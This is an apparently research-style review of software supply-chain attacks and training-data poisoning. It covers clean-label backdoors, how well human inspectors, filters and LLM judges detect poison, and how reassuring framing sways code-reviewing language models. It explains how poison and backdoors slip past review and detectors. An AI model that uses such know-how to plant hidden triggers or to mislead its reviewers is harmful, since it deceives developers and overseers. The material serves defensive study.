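Jia Tan spent more than two years earning trust within the XZ project. In several recent attacks on software packages, the attackers instead appear to have taken over accounts that people already trusted.

Lupin & Holmes' *node-ipc Compromised* (2026) examines a May 2026 attack on a widely used npm package. One of the package's maintainers had been silent for years but could still publish. The maintainer's contact address belonged to a defunct company whose internet domain had expired. Lupin & Holmes stress that each of these facts is harmless by itself. They think the attacker took over the domain and used it to reset the maintainer's password, although they did not observe this. The XZ pattern of a newcomer asking for more control would not have appeared here, because the account already had publishing rights.

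Other attackers have used automated accounts. In July 2026 an attacker inserted code that steals passwords and other credentials into four npm packages from the AsyncAPI project, which together had more than 3 million weekly downloads. Datadog Security Labs' *Compromised AsyncAPI npm packages* (2026) concludes that the attacker had probably obtained the credentials of the bot that publishes the project's releases. Grafana Labs' *Post incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* reports that on 14 May 2026 an attacker used the software company's delivery bot to make a malicious commit, then copied data from the company's repositories. Its security team learned of this on 16 May from an extortion demand.

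Bots like these exist to make frequent, repetitive changes, so one more is unlikely to surprise reviewers. Reviewers may find the account name more reassuring than any description. Datasets on public hubs also have owners with names and reputations, and an attacker who took over an established account could exploit both.

### What reviewers missed, and why

| Case | Harmful version released | What somebody noticed | Attack identified | Time between |
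|---|---|---|---|---|
| XZ Utils | 24 February 2024 | Slow logins and tool errors | 28 March 2024 | 33 days |
| event-stream | 5 October 2018 | A warning about an outdated function | 20 November 2018 | 46 days |
| SolarWinds | March 2020 | An unfamiliar phone on an employee's account | 12 December 2020 | More than 8 months |
| Grafana Labs | 14 May 2026 | An extortion demand | 16 May 2026 | 2 days |

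One of these discoveries began with an extortion demand. Each of the others began when someone checked something small, even though it had a plausible innocent explanation. None began with someone reading the harmful code. In the event-stream case, three weeks passed between the first report of the warning and the first suspicion of an attack.

The attackers often put the harmful part where nobody was expected to read it. XZ's test files looked like random bytes, event-stream's attacker used an encrypted file that passed for sample data, and SolarWinds' customers received a finished program without its source code. Reviewers of any kind of submission can usefully list the parts that nobody is expected to read and ask how else somebody could check them. With XZ, a reviewer might have asked Jia Tan for the program that generated the test files. Collin has since said he would want such a program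 before similar files return.

It is harder to say how much the stated purposes contributed. The XZ files had a convincing purpose, but they also came from a trusted maintainer who prepared the releases, and the project had very few reviewers. Any of these might have been enough. Tarr had stopped paying attention to event-stream, so the attacker may not have needed a good reason for adding a package.

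The Minnesota study comes closest to separating the effect of earned trust from that of a good description, because its invented contributors had no record of good work and had to rely mainly on how they described their patches. Their bugs did not get into the kernel, while Jia Tan's backdoor did get into XZ. This might mean that earned trust matters more, but the kernel has many more reviewers than XZ had, and a handful of patches is too few to settle the question.

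### How far the comparison with data holds

The lessons about people and files should apply fairly directly to datasets. Whether a file contains code or training examples, its supplier can do harm after years of good work, a thief can take over an account, and the file can change after somebody has approved it.

The comparison is weaker when it comes to how the harm happens. A computer follows a program's instructions step by step, and an investigator can watch it do so. Freund compared what the computer did with the backdoor active and inactive, and looked for where they diverged. This led him to the harmful code even though, by his own description, he was not a security researcher. Collin could then remove it and publish clean releases. Developers can also rebuild a program from its source to see whether they get the same result.

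Poisoned data acts only through training, which blends the influence of all the examples into the same parameters, so no particular part of the model corresponds to a particular example. Deleting a bad example from the dataset doesn't change a model already trained on it. An investigator could train a second model without the suspect data and compare the two, but this would be very expensive for a large model. The outcome may also depend on the training method, as Guo and colleagues found with harmless examples.

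The XZ attack needed a script to activate the planted files, which gave reviewers a second thing to notice. Poisoned examples need no such script, because the developer activates them by training on the dataset as intended.

Looking for side effects may also work less well for finding attacks on models. The XZ backdoor slowed logins because it had to search the computer's memory each time. A poisoned model performs the same calculations as a clean one of the same design, only with different numbers, so it runs no slower and produces no error messages. Its unwanted behaviour may appear only with the trigger, and even then, users who are used to chatbots making mistakes might not report it. Software developers had a clearer idea of what was normal. Freund, for example, knew that a login should take about 0.3 seconds.

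Much training data should be easier to read than XZ's test files were, since most of the data for language models is ordinary text or code. But a reader can still miss a pattern like pancakes on Tuesdays.

These cases are also a biased sample, because all of them except the Minnesota study became known when somebody discovered the attack. Harmful patches that a maintainer rejects on sight rarely become famous, so the well-known cases probably make ordinary review look worse than it is. Attacks that cause no slow logins, strange warnings or extortion demands may never be discovered, which would make discovery through side effects look more dependable than it is. Nobody knows how many rejected patches or undiscovered attacks there are. After its own investigation, SolarWinds warned that similar tampering might be going on unnoticed at other software companies.

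## Correctly labelled examples that carry a backdoor

Much of the early research on backdoors used image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories such as "dog" or "frog". Each training example is a picture with a label, so a reviewer would naturally check whether the label fits the picture. An attacker can pass this check by using only correct labels.

### From wrong labels to right ones

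The first well-known backdoors relied on wrong labels. In one *BadNets* experiment, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a traffic-sign detector partly on pictures of stop signs with a small sticker added, labelled as speed-limit signs. The detector recognised ordinary signs about as well as one trained on clean data, but it misclassified more than 90% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. When the researchers put a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

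Anyone who opened those training pictures would have seen that the labels were wrong. This did not matter in the situation Gu and colleagues considered, where the attacker is a company hired to train the model. The customer never inspects the poisoned pictures. They test the finished model on their own pictures, which have no stickers, and it does well.

Wrong labels are a bigger problem for an attacker who has to get data past a reviewer. Tsipras, Turner and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, showed how easily a reviewer could find them. They trained a simple classifier on 1,024 trusted pictures and used it to rank 50,000 pictures, including 100 poisoned ones, by how badly each label seemed to fit. About 20 of the 300 worst-fitting pictures were poisoned, whereas a random sample of 300 would usually have included one or none. A person looking through the worst-fitting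 pictures could see that some labels were plainly wrong.

By then, *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) had already described an attack that needed no wrong labels, and had introduced the term "clean-label" for such attacks. The attacker does not need access to the labelling process. They can leave pictures on the web for a crawler to collect and an honest person to label correctly.

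In their simplest test, Shafahi and colleagues added one poisoned picture to the training data of a classifier that told dogs from fish, aiming to make it misjudge a picture they had chosen in advance. All 1,099 attempts succeeded, and overall accuracy fell by an average of only 0.2%. The conditions favoured the attacker, because the researchers retrained only the last layer of an existing model, and that layer had more adjustable numbers than there were training pictures. When they retrained a whole model, they used about 50 poisoned pictures and succeeded at most 60% of the time.

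That attack had no trigger and affected only the chosen picture, so it was not a backdoor. The following year, Tsipras and colleagues combined correct labels with a trigger. Researchers now call the older method, which relies on wrong labels, dirty-label poisoning.

The same distinction applies to text, as Kirci and Gursoy (2025) explain with the example of hate speech in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*. In a dirty-label attack, a hateful post carries the trigger and the label "not hateful", which a reader can see is false. In a clean-label attack, that label is true because the trigger is placed in a post that isn't hateful. They write that researchers generally consider clean-label attacks harder to carry out, but also harder to find by inspecting the data.

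### What a label check leaves out

Checking a label confirms that it is correct, but not which part of the picture a model will use to predict it. During training, a model can learn to use anything in the pictures that helps it predict the labels. Suppose that many of the cat pictures in a dataset have a thin blue border and no other pictures do. The model may learn to treat the border as evidence of a cat, and later classify a picture of a dog with a blue border as a cat. A labeller checking the dataset would approve every picture labelled "cat", because each one does show a cat.

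Correct labels make the attacker's task harder. When Tsipras and colleagues only added a trigger to correctly labelled pictures, the attack mostly failed. Even with a quarter of the pictures poisoned, it succeeded more than half the time for only one category. A model that can already recognise a bird by its beak and wings gains little from also learning the trigger. The attacks that worked used pictures that people could still recognise but whose ordinary content was harder for a model to learn from. The parts of a picture that are easy for a model to use can differ from those that are easy for people, and a person checking labels checks only the parts that people use.

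The label "bird" on such a picture is true but incomplete, much like the stated purpose of the brevity dataset.

### How professional inspectors did

In *META-SIFT* (2022), Zeng, Pan and colleagues tested whether people can find poisoned pictures by looking at them. They did this because many defences need a small reference set of pictures known to be clean, which a person would normally have to choose. One detector caught 99.95% of poisoned pictures when all 100 of its reference pictures were clean, but only 3.11% when one of the 100 was poisoned.

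The researchers made 16 datasets of 1,000 pictures each from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of very small colour pictures in ten categories. They poisoned 100 pictures in each dataset, using a different published attack for each. They then recruited 48 professionals from three data-labelling companies and assigned three to each dataset. Each person inspected only one dataset, so that practice on one attack could not affect the results on another. The inspectors saw each picture with its label and judged whether the picture was clean and matched the label.

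| What the attack changed | Datasets | Inspectors | Share of poisoned pictures caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 1 | 3 | About 92% |
| Label and picture | 10 | 30 | About 89% |
| Picture only | 5 | 15 | Under 14% |

The inspectors also flagged about 9% of the clean pictures. Someone who flagged 10% of the pictures at random would catch about 10% of the poisoned ones, so the inspectors did little better than chance when only the picture had changed. If their false-alarm rate was the same for every kind of attack, an inspector of such a dataset would have flagged about 14 poisoned pictures and 82 clean ones. About one flag in seven would have been correct, compared with slightly more than half when only the label had changed.

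Inspectors with the same job and instructions caught about nine in ten poisoned pictures when the labels were wrong, so inattention can't explain this difference. They could check each picture against its label. Clean-label poison matches its label, so it passes that check however careful the inspectors are. They also had to judge whether each picture was clean, but they had only a general sense of what an unaltered picture looks like to go on.

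This supports the first step of the argument about cover purposes, that reviewers judge data by comparing it with what they expect to see. It does not show that a different question would have helped, because Zeng and colleagues asked everyone the same question. Settling that would require experiments that vary reviewers' instructions.

The study has other limits. The 92% figure comes from three people inspecting pictures from one collection, CIFAR-10, and the researchers suggest that people's performance may depend on how detailed the pictures are and what they show. CIFAR-10 pictures measure only 32 by 32 pixels, so even an unaltered picture of a frog can look like a green smudge. Slight tampering might be easier to see in a large photograph. Poisoned pictures also made up a tenth of each dataset, far more than in many real attacks, and reviewers who rarely see them may be quicker to accept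 an odd picture.

Even an inspector who caught 89% of the 100 poisoned pictures would let through about 11, which may be too many. Zeng and colleagues found that several defences failed badly when less than 3% of their reference pictures were poisoned.

The researchers also tested five automated methods of choosing clean pictures, but none was accurate enough across the attacks they tried to safely replace the human inspectors. For one clean-label attack, they had each method choose the 100 pictures it rated cleanest in the category the attacker was targeting. Choosing at random would have given about 90 clean pictures, but one method chose 100 poisoned ones. Overall, people did much better than the automated methods when labels were wrong, but worse than most of them when only the pictures had changed.

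Zeng and colleagues' own method did better. It divides a dataset so that a model trained on one part makes large errors on the other, on the theory that poisoned and clean pictures teach a model different things. It selected only clean pictures under a wide range of attacks. Selecting clean pictures is easier than finding all the poison, because the method can leave out any doubtful picture.

### Planted triggers and natural features

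Zeng and colleagues' method depends on an assumption about how poisoned pictures differ from clean ones. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that every method of detecting backdoors needs some assumption of this kind, because without one, a backdoor trigger is indistinguishable from a feature that occurs naturally in the data.

They argue for this mainly with examples. In the first, they pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left the labels alone. The trained model was then more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared in a picture of something else. But a photograph of a cat in a hat could be real, so it is not obvious that a detector should flag it.

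The second example needs no attacker. ImageNet has a category for tennis balls, and adding a tennis ball to another picture can push a model trained on the unaltered collection towards answering "tennis ball". Earlier researchers had found that antlers similarly make a model trained on CIFAR-10 more likely to answer "deer". Khaddaj and colleagues point out that most definitions would still count the tennis ball as a backdoor.

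Dao, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*, tested sunglasses as a trigger for a face-recognition model trained on photographs of ten volunteers. Before they had poisoned any data, the model mistook one volunteer for a particular other volunteer about 26% of the time when the first wore sunglasses. They think this happened because the second person's ordinary glasses resembled the sunglasses. Removing the training photographs that most resembled the trigger greatly reduced the effect. A reviewer who found this pattern in a stranger's dataset might well suspect an attack.

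Khaddaj and colleagues go through the existing defences and identify what each group assumes:

| Assumption | When it fails |
|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean examples look different in the model's internal numbers | The attacker knows about the defence and avoids the difference |
| The trigger has a certain form, such as being small | The trigger is an ordinary object, such as a hat |
| Poisoned examples do not help a model with clean ones | The poisoned examples have correct labels and do help |
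| Common features, found in more examples than an attacker could alter, are enough for good accuracy | The model also needs features that only a few examples have |

They then propose their own assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define *g*(*k*) as the model's average performance on examples that have a feature when exactly *k* of its training examples have that feature. The strength of the feature is *g*(*k* + 1) − *g*(*k*), the change in performance from one more training example with the feature. One more photograph of a rare dog breed can noticeably improve a model's recognition of that breed, while one more photograph with grass in it changes very little.

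A working backdoor must be strong by this measure at some point, because the model starts out ignoring the trigger and ends up responding to it. If a natural feature is stronger, it would make a better trigger, and Khaddaj and colleagues see no reason for a defence to flag the backdoor first.

They estimated these strengths by training 100,000 models on random halves of CIFAR-10 for each attack, then removed the 10% of pictures that their method rated most suspicious. In four clean-label tests, the poisoned models correctly classified between 42% and 76% of pictures with the trigger. New models trained on the remaining pictures correctly classified about 84% of them. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by two to three percentage points. Clean-label backdoors can therefore be detected, at least by somebody who can train that many small models and whose assumption holds.

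It did not hold in one of the dirty-label tests. The dataset contained so much poison that one more poisoned picture made no difference to the model, so the trigger appeared to have almost no strength. Training on smaller samples of the data solved the problem, but the researchers had diagnosed it by examining pictures they already knew were poisoned, and a reviewer would not have that information.

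### What the impossibility results rule out

*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) considers a detector that must decide whether a training set contains a backdoor. The detector is given the exact probability of every possible clean example, which is far more information than any reviewer has. It has no information about what the attacker does, so it must work for every kind of clean data and every backdoor that differs enough from that data. Pichler and colleagues prove that if there are infinitely many possible examples, no such detector can guarantee better results than a coin toss.

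Even perfect knowledge of clean data is not enough to detect poisoned examples. Suppose that clean examples come at random from an enormous pool, and that the attacker takes theirs from a secret part that makes up a small fraction of the same pool. Each poisoned example could equally well have been a clean one, so examining it doesn't help. The only clue would be that some examples turn up more often than they should, but if the secret part is itself vast, no example will turn up twice.

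If the number of possible examples is finite, a large enough dataset makes detection possible. For a fixed error rate, the minimum dataset size grows roughly with √(β*X*), where *X* is the number of possible examples and β sets how much poisoned and clean data may overlap. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values with 256 possible levels each, so *X* has more than 7,000 digits. Unless β is extremely small, the minimum number of training pictures also has thousands of digits. Pichler and colleagues conclude that universal detection is feasible only for the smallest datasets of simple tables.

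When β is zero, poisoned examples can never occur in clean data, and this obstacle disappears. Dirty-label poison is closer to that situation than clean-label poison, because a clean dataset should contain few stop signs labelled as speed-limit signs but could include a correctly labelled photo of a cat in a hat.

These results rule out a detector that works on any data against any attack without assumptions, but they do not show that any particular backdoor is undetectable. As Pichler and colleagues write, detection can still work in specific scenarios, and published methods have succeeded in some. The proof shows that every detector has some weakness, but not that an attacker could find it. It also requires only that the poison differ enough from clean data, so the poison that defeats a detector might do nothing to a model. Real attackers need poison that affects the model, which limits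 their choices and gives defenders something to look for.

This proof and the argument of Khaddaj and colleagues are both about what can be detected from data or a trained model. They do not apply to provenance records, which might show who added the hats.

A stated purpose could supply the missing assumption only for features it excludes, and "photographs of pets" does not exclude hats. Removing every feature that might be a trigger isn't a good solution either, because a model that had never seen antlers would probably be worse at recognising deer.

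Pichler and colleagues also criticise how researchers test defences. Almost all the published methods they reviewed had been tested only on models with backdoors, with no report of how often they wrongly flagged a clean model.

### Recent filters for images

Later work largely supports the distinction between dirty-label and clean-label poison. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) finds that checking whether labels match pictures is suited to catching dirty-label attacks, but that clean-label poison defeats simple versions of this check. Clean-label poison also defeats basic spectral filters, which look for examples that produce unusual values inside a model.

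Even a detector designed for clean-label backdoors can fail when its assumption about poisoned examples does not hold. PoisonSpot (2025) tracks how each training example influences a model and relies on poisoned examples scoring differently from clean ones. In a test for *Checkerboard* (2026), the clean pictures' scores varied so much that the 20 poisoned ones did not stand out. PoisonSpot missed most of them and raised many false alarms. The same people designed the attack and ran the test, so the result is weak evidence of how PoisonSpot performs against other attacks.

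Some researchers have tried to build filters that rely on fewer assumptions. *FLARE* (2024) points out that several advanced filters rely on an unstated assumption that a model learns the link between trigger and label more easily than it learns ordinary features. Its filter combines unusual signals from every layer of a model, then divides the dataset into two groups. It was effective against 22 attacks, but it still depends on poisoned examples leaving unusual signals somewhere in the model.

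*LoRA as Oracle* (2026) reports a failure of this kind in tests of trained models. No method reliably identified which category a clean-label attack had targeted. The researchers could adjust their own score to recognise one of these attacks, but the adjusted score failed on dirty-label attacks and rated clean models as more suspicious than backdoored ones. Two other detectors they built also failed. They think any traces clean-label poison left were within the normal variation of clean data.

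Models that handle both pictures and text learn from pictures paired with captions or answers, and a common filter for this data scores how well each picture matches its text. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested one such filter, CLIPScore, on 19 attacks. Like the human inspectors, it tended to find either nearly all of the poison or hardly any, catching more than 90% of the poisoned pairs in six attacks and less than 10% in ten. In an attack that its creators describe as clean-label, CLIPScore caught 7.6%, and a filter that uses a language model to look for inconsistencies between picture and text caught 8%.

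Li and colleagues' own filter, TraceGuard, caught 90% of the poison in that attack and wrongly removed about 6% of the clean pairs. It searches the whole dataset for recurring phrases and for pairs whose pictures resemble one group of examples while their texts resemble another. It does not test whether a caption suits its picture. Across all 19 attacks, it caught an average of 98.4% of the poison, with a false-alarm rate of 5.4%.

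TraceGuard is less dependable than it looks from these averages. Li and colleagues tested one attack with different amounts of poison, and TraceGuard missed the poison at all four levels below 5% of the data. It also removed between 5% and 20% of the examples from datasets with no poison. In one test, an attacker who knew how TraceGuard worked could reduce its detection rate to 1%, although this also made the attack much weaker.

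A high detection rate did not always stop the attack. In one case TraceGuard removed 91% of the poisoned pairs and the attack worked as well as before. Removing all of them would have cut its success rate to under 2%. This fits Souly and colleagues' finding that a small number of poisoned documents could be enough to backdoor a language model.

### Recent filters for text

Labels are a weaker safeguard for chatbots than for classifiers. A request for a recipe has thousands of acceptable answers, so a reviewer can reject a bad answer but has no single correct one to compare a good answer with. Poisoned answers may also contain nothing suspicious, as in Draganov and colleagues' brevity dataset, which carries a hidden bias.

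Besides Poison Fountain's output, Zhang and colleagues ran three published collections of poisoned data through developers' filters, along with a clean version of each. The collections came from attacks on a review classifier, a code-completion model and a chat model. The shares of poisoned and clean examples that passed the filters never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points, and in some cases the poisoned share was higher. Some of the poisoned examples may not be clean-label.

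A classifier trained to judge text quality can score bad data higher than ordinary text. Zhang and colleagues tested Poison Fountain's text with a classifier from DCLM, an open project for building pretraining datasets. The classifier rated 42.6% of the text as good enough to keep, compared with 11.2% of ordinary English web pages.

*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested filters on a set of mathematics questions and answers that was meant to come from many contributors. The set contained 5,040 harmless examples and 100 poisoned ones intended to make the trained model reveal other contributors' data. The researchers set the statistical filters to flag 2% of the examples, close to the true share of poison, which a real reviewer would not know. Most filters still found none of the poisoned examples, and the best one missed more than half.

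The researchers also tried an LLM judge, which did no better than the best statistical filter. Its instructions were fairly thorough, but it checked each question and answer in isolation from the rest of the data. It was told to consider whether the pair suited the task, whether the answer responded to the question, and whether the content was safe and respected privacy.

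## How instructions and descriptions sway reviewers

Zeng and colleagues left open whether a different question would have helped their inspectors find poisoned pictures. Researchers have tested the effect of such changes in code review. They give reviewers identical code, vary only the instructions or description, and compare what the reviewers catch. A difference in results is a framing effect, a change in judgement caused by how something is presented when its content stays the same. These experiments all used code, so any conclusions about datasets are inferences.

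### Asking people to look for security flaws

In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people, most of them software engineers, to review a 160-line change to a program. The change let users register for a website and contained two vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could exploit). When a database request failed, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also scrambled passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break.

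The researchers randomly divided the reviewers into four groups. They gave one group no special instructions and told the other three that they were interested in security problems. Two of those three groups also received a checklist. One group's checklist had 22 questions, some of which did not apply to the code, and the other's had seven, all relevant.

| Instructions | Found the exposed password | Noticed MD5 |
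|---|---|---|
| None about security | 1 of 33 | 7 of 33 |
| Look for security problems | 19 of 41 | 25 of 41 |
| The same, with the long checklist | 16 of 35 | 20 of 35 |
| The same, with the short checklist | 19 of 41 | 28 of 41 |

Asking reviewers to look for security problems raised the share who found the exposed password from 3% to 46%, and the share who noticed MD5 from 21% to 61%. Braz and colleagues write that the instruction made reviewers eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but this figure is a ratio of odds, not probabilities. For MD5, the odds rose nearly sixfold, from about 0.27 (7 people noticed it and 26 missed it) to about 1.56 (25 noticed it and 16 missed it), while the share who noticed it only about tripled.

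The checklists made no significant difference, although even the short one covered both flaws. Of the 76 people who had a checklist, 32 said it had helped, and a few admitted ignoring it or reading it only after finishing. The most common reason they gave for missing MD5 was a lack of knowledge, and a reminder to check the method does little to help someone who thinks MD5 is a good one.

Many of the reviewers without security instructions were focused on other things. One explained, "I was optimizing for code structure/readability/architecture instead of security". Three others said that finding security flaws was not their responsibility.

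The instruction did more than make people readier to complain, because a remark counted only if it identified one of the two flaws. But the study does not report how many false alarms each group raised, so the extra detections may have come with more of them. The reviewers may also have been unusually conscientious, since 357 of the 522 people who opened the experiment never finished it.

An earlier experiment, in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021), shows how much depends on what a reviewer already knows. The researchers gave 146 people code that failed to check user input. For 80 of them, the flaw allowed SQL injection, a famous attack in which somebody types database commands into an ordinary field. For the other 66, it let users enter a negative number and benefit from it. Although both flaws come from the same mistake, 65% of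 reviewers found the famous one and only 21% found the other.

The researchers then told the reviewers that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let the 80 who had missed it look again. This time, 20 of them found it. The warning helped much more with SQL injection, which 13 of 28 people found, than with the negative number, which 7 of 52 found. By analogy, a general warning about poisoning might help dataset reviewers much more with kinds of poison they have read about than with kinds that are new to them.

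Nobody looked a second time without a warning, so the second look itself may explain part of the improvement, a problem that the random groups in the 2022 experiment avoid. The warning also misled some people. The researchers had planted an ordinary bug in the same code, and eight people who missed the negative-number flaw thought it was the vulnerability. A dataset reviewer who expects poison could similarly mistake a harmless oddity for it and stop looking.

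The two experiments show that reviewers miss things they are not looking for. They do not show that a reassuring description makes people look less closely, because no participant was told that the code was safe. Experiments with language models have tested the effect of reassurance directly.

### Telling a model that code is safe

Researchers can show a language model the same file under several descriptions because the model starts afresh each time. This is difficult with people, who remember files they have reviewed. In *When AI Agrees Too Much*, Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) used this difference to test six models on 497 program files from real projects. Of these, 247 contained a known vulnerability, and 250 were versions in which developers had fixed it.

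Each model reviewed every file under five framings. One was neutral. Two were warnings, one that the file might contain vulnerabilities and one that it did contain a particular type. The other two were reassurances, one suggesting that the code was secure and one stating that it had no vulnerability of a particular type.

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, gave the most dramatic result. Under neutral wording it flagged 97.2% of the vulnerable files and 96.8% of the fixed ones. After the firm reassurance it flagged 3.6% and 2.0%. It went from calling almost everything vulnerable to calling almost everything safe, and it barely told the two kinds of file apart in either case. The results for vulnerable files alone would therefore give the false impression that one sentence had ruined an excellent reviewer.

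Subtracting a reviewer's false-alarm rate from its detection rate gives a simple measure of how well it separates good items from bad ones. A perfect reviewer scores 100 points, and one that flags at random scores zero. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.4 points under neutral wording and 1.6 after the reassurance.

| Model | Neutral: vulnerable / fixed files flagged | Told the code was safe: vulnerable / fixed files flagged | Difference, before and after |
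|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% / 96.8% | 3.6% / 2.0% | 0.4 → 1.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% / 68.4% | 8.5% / 5.2% | 0.0 → 3.3 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% / 95.2% | 53.8% / 49.2% | 1.6 → 4.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% / 92.8% | 79.4% / 66.4% | 2.7 → 13.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% / 95.7% | 75.5% / 54.9% | 1.7 → 20.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% / 88.0% | 88.8% / 71.2% | 7.7 → 17.6 |

The difference grew for all six models. After the reassurance, Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model from Anthropic, flagged 6.9 percentage points fewer of the vulnerable files and 16.8 points fewer of the fixed ones. By this measure, the false reassurance made it slightly better at telling vulnerable files from fixed ones.

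A model can also flag a vulnerable file by luck, if it complains about something else in the file. Alexopoulos and colleagues therefore compared the models' explanations with the actual fixes. Opus 4.5 named the real vulnerability in 54.0% of its flags on vulnerable files under neutral wording, and in 61.5% after the reassurance. Multiplied by the detection rates, these shares mean that it found the real flaw in about 52% of vulnerable files under neutral wording and 55% after the reassurance. On balance, the flags that disappeared seem to have named the wrong problem. The same calculation gives 41% and 44% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

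GPT-4o-mini missed real flaws that it had found under neutral wording. It named the right flaw in 8 of its 9 remaining flags, but 247 files were vulnerable. Under neutral wording, it must have correctly identified flaws in roughly 70 or more of them, because no model's explanations were wrong more than 71% of the time.

The false-alarm rates in the table are too high, because a file in which developers have fixed one vulnerability can still contain others. The researchers checked 240 flags on fixed files, spread evenly across the six models, and found that a quarter pointed to a real bug that developers later fixed. For Opus 4.5, the share was 57.5%. If that sample is typical, Opus 4.5 raised false alarms on about 37% of the fixed files under neutral wording, rather than 88%. Testing a dataset check on a supposedly clean dataset can overstate false alarms in the same way, since some of them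 may be real problems that nobody had noticed.

Milder wording mattered less. The suggestion that the code was secure lowered the detection rate by less than two points in four of the six models. Warnings made little difference to most of the models, which already flagged nearly every file. Claude 3.5 Haiku, however, flagged fewer vulnerable files after the mild warning.

### Who wrote it and what others concluded

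Reviewers are more likely to know who sent something, or that it has already passed some check, than to be told outright that it is safe. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested cues of this kind on eight models. They used 435 vulnerable functions, the fixed version of each, and another 2,212 vulnerable samples in two other programming languages.

The researchers kept the code the same and varied three kinds of cue. They attributed the code to either a principal security engineer or a newly hired junior developer. They reminded the model of either the benefits of recognising safe code or the damage from missing vulnerable code. They also told the model that an automated analysis had marked the code either safe or vulnerable. They tried two wordings for each kind of cue.

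The wording of the task had the largest and most consistent effect. Every model found fewer vulnerabilities when the prompt emphasised the benefits of recognising safe code, such as avoiding delays. In the main set of functions, this emphasis lowered the average detection rate by about 25 points compared with a neutral prompt. A prompt that requested the same judgement but reminded the model of the damage from missed vulnerabilities left the rate almost unchanged.

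As in the experiment by Alexopoulos and colleagues, detections and false alarms moved together. Across 48 combinations of model and cue, a one-point change in the detection rate went with a 0.99-point change in the false-alarm rate. Whatever the cue, 49% to 55% of the flagged functions were vulnerable, about what random flagging would have achieved, since half of all the functions were vulnerable. Shahriar and colleagues compare the cues to a volume knob because they make a model flag more or less without making it better at choosing what to flag.

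Suppose a reviewer gives each item a suspicion score and flags every item above some threshold, and that reassurance raises the threshold. The reviewer then flags fewer items, both bad and good, but the order of the scores stays the same. If this were the only effect, a dataset reviewer could largely avoid it by ranking the examples and inspecting the few hundred most suspicious, however low their scores. A description that made the reviewer read less carefully would do more damage, because it would make the scores less accurate.

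Moving the threshold may not be a mistake. If experienced engineers write safer code, a doubtful line is less likely to be a flaw when one of them wrote it, and a reviewer should need more evidence before flagging it. Shahriar and colleagues reject this argument. They argue that a useful warning would lead to closer inspection, which should not produce more false alarms on good code, and that an author's prestige does not remove a vulnerability. The argument still has some force, because a reviewer who remains unsure after looking closely has good reason to take a credible warning into account. It is much weaker when the cue comes from a possible attacker, because anyone can claim to be an expert or write a reassuring dataset card.

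Some models reacted the opposite way. GPT-5.2's detection rate for vulnerable functions was about nine percentage points lower when the researchers told it that an earlier analysis had marked the code vulnerable than when they told it the code had been marked safe. The author's stated seniority barely changed Claude Sonnet 4.6's overall detection rate, but that average hid different verdicts on 27 vulnerable functions. The model caught 12 of them only when the supposed author was a junior developer, and the other 15 only when it was a security engineer.

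Extra flags did not always mean that the model understood the flaw. When told that a security engineer had written the code, GPT-5.2 flagged nine vulnerable functions that it had passed both under neutral wording and when told that a junior developer had written them. It named the real flaw in two, was partly right about two more and was wrong about the other five. The researchers limited explanations to ten words, which they acknowledge may have restricted the models' reasoning.

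The cues mattered more when the flaw was subtle. Changing the author shifted detection by about 17 points for vulnerabilities that a reviewer can find only by following what the program does, but by about 9 points for those with a recognisable pattern. An LLM judge might likewise rely more on the description when poison has no obvious signs, as long as the judge had some chance of noticing the poison.

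### Assurances and alarms

It is harder to establish whether reassurance also makes a reviewer look less closely, because that requires evidence about how the reviewer reached a verdict. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, come closest to providing it. They gave models short functions along with notes from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. Some notes were true, while others falsely assured the model that a missing safety check was present or warned that an existing check was missing. Every false note contradicted something visible in the function.

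The researchers compared each false note with a true note about the same part of the same function. This matters because any note, true or false, draws attention to the code it mentions. The full study covered 916 pairs of vulnerable and fixed functions and eleven model configurations from four companies.

False assurances lowered the share of vulnerable functions that the model deepseek-chat found from 75% with true notes to 64%. In a later test of seven more models, false assurances significantly lowered the detection rate of four, by 13 to 19 points. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the eleven configurations, and they sometimes raised it. Deepseek-chat correctly passed 79% of the fixed functions when a note falsely claimed that a check was missing, compared with 67% when the notes were true. The alarm apparently led the model to the relevant line, where it found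 the check.

The models' written answers suggest why the two kinds of falsehood had such different effects. Deepseek-chat disputed a false alarm in 80% of its answers but a false assurance in only 28%. Models typically checked the line when a note claimed that something was missing from it, but when a note claimed that everything was in order, they often repeated the claim as fact and moved on.

False assurances might be harder to disprove than false alarms, since a reviewer can refute an alarm by finding one check but must read more widely to be sure that a check is absent. To test this, Liu and Gao asked deepseek-chat only to compare each claim with the code. It refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms, so it could usually recognise a false assurance when asked to check. Difficulty may still explain part of the gap, since among 57 pairs of functions, the model refuted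 every false assurance about the vulnerable version in 36 pairs and every false alarm about the fixed version in 48.

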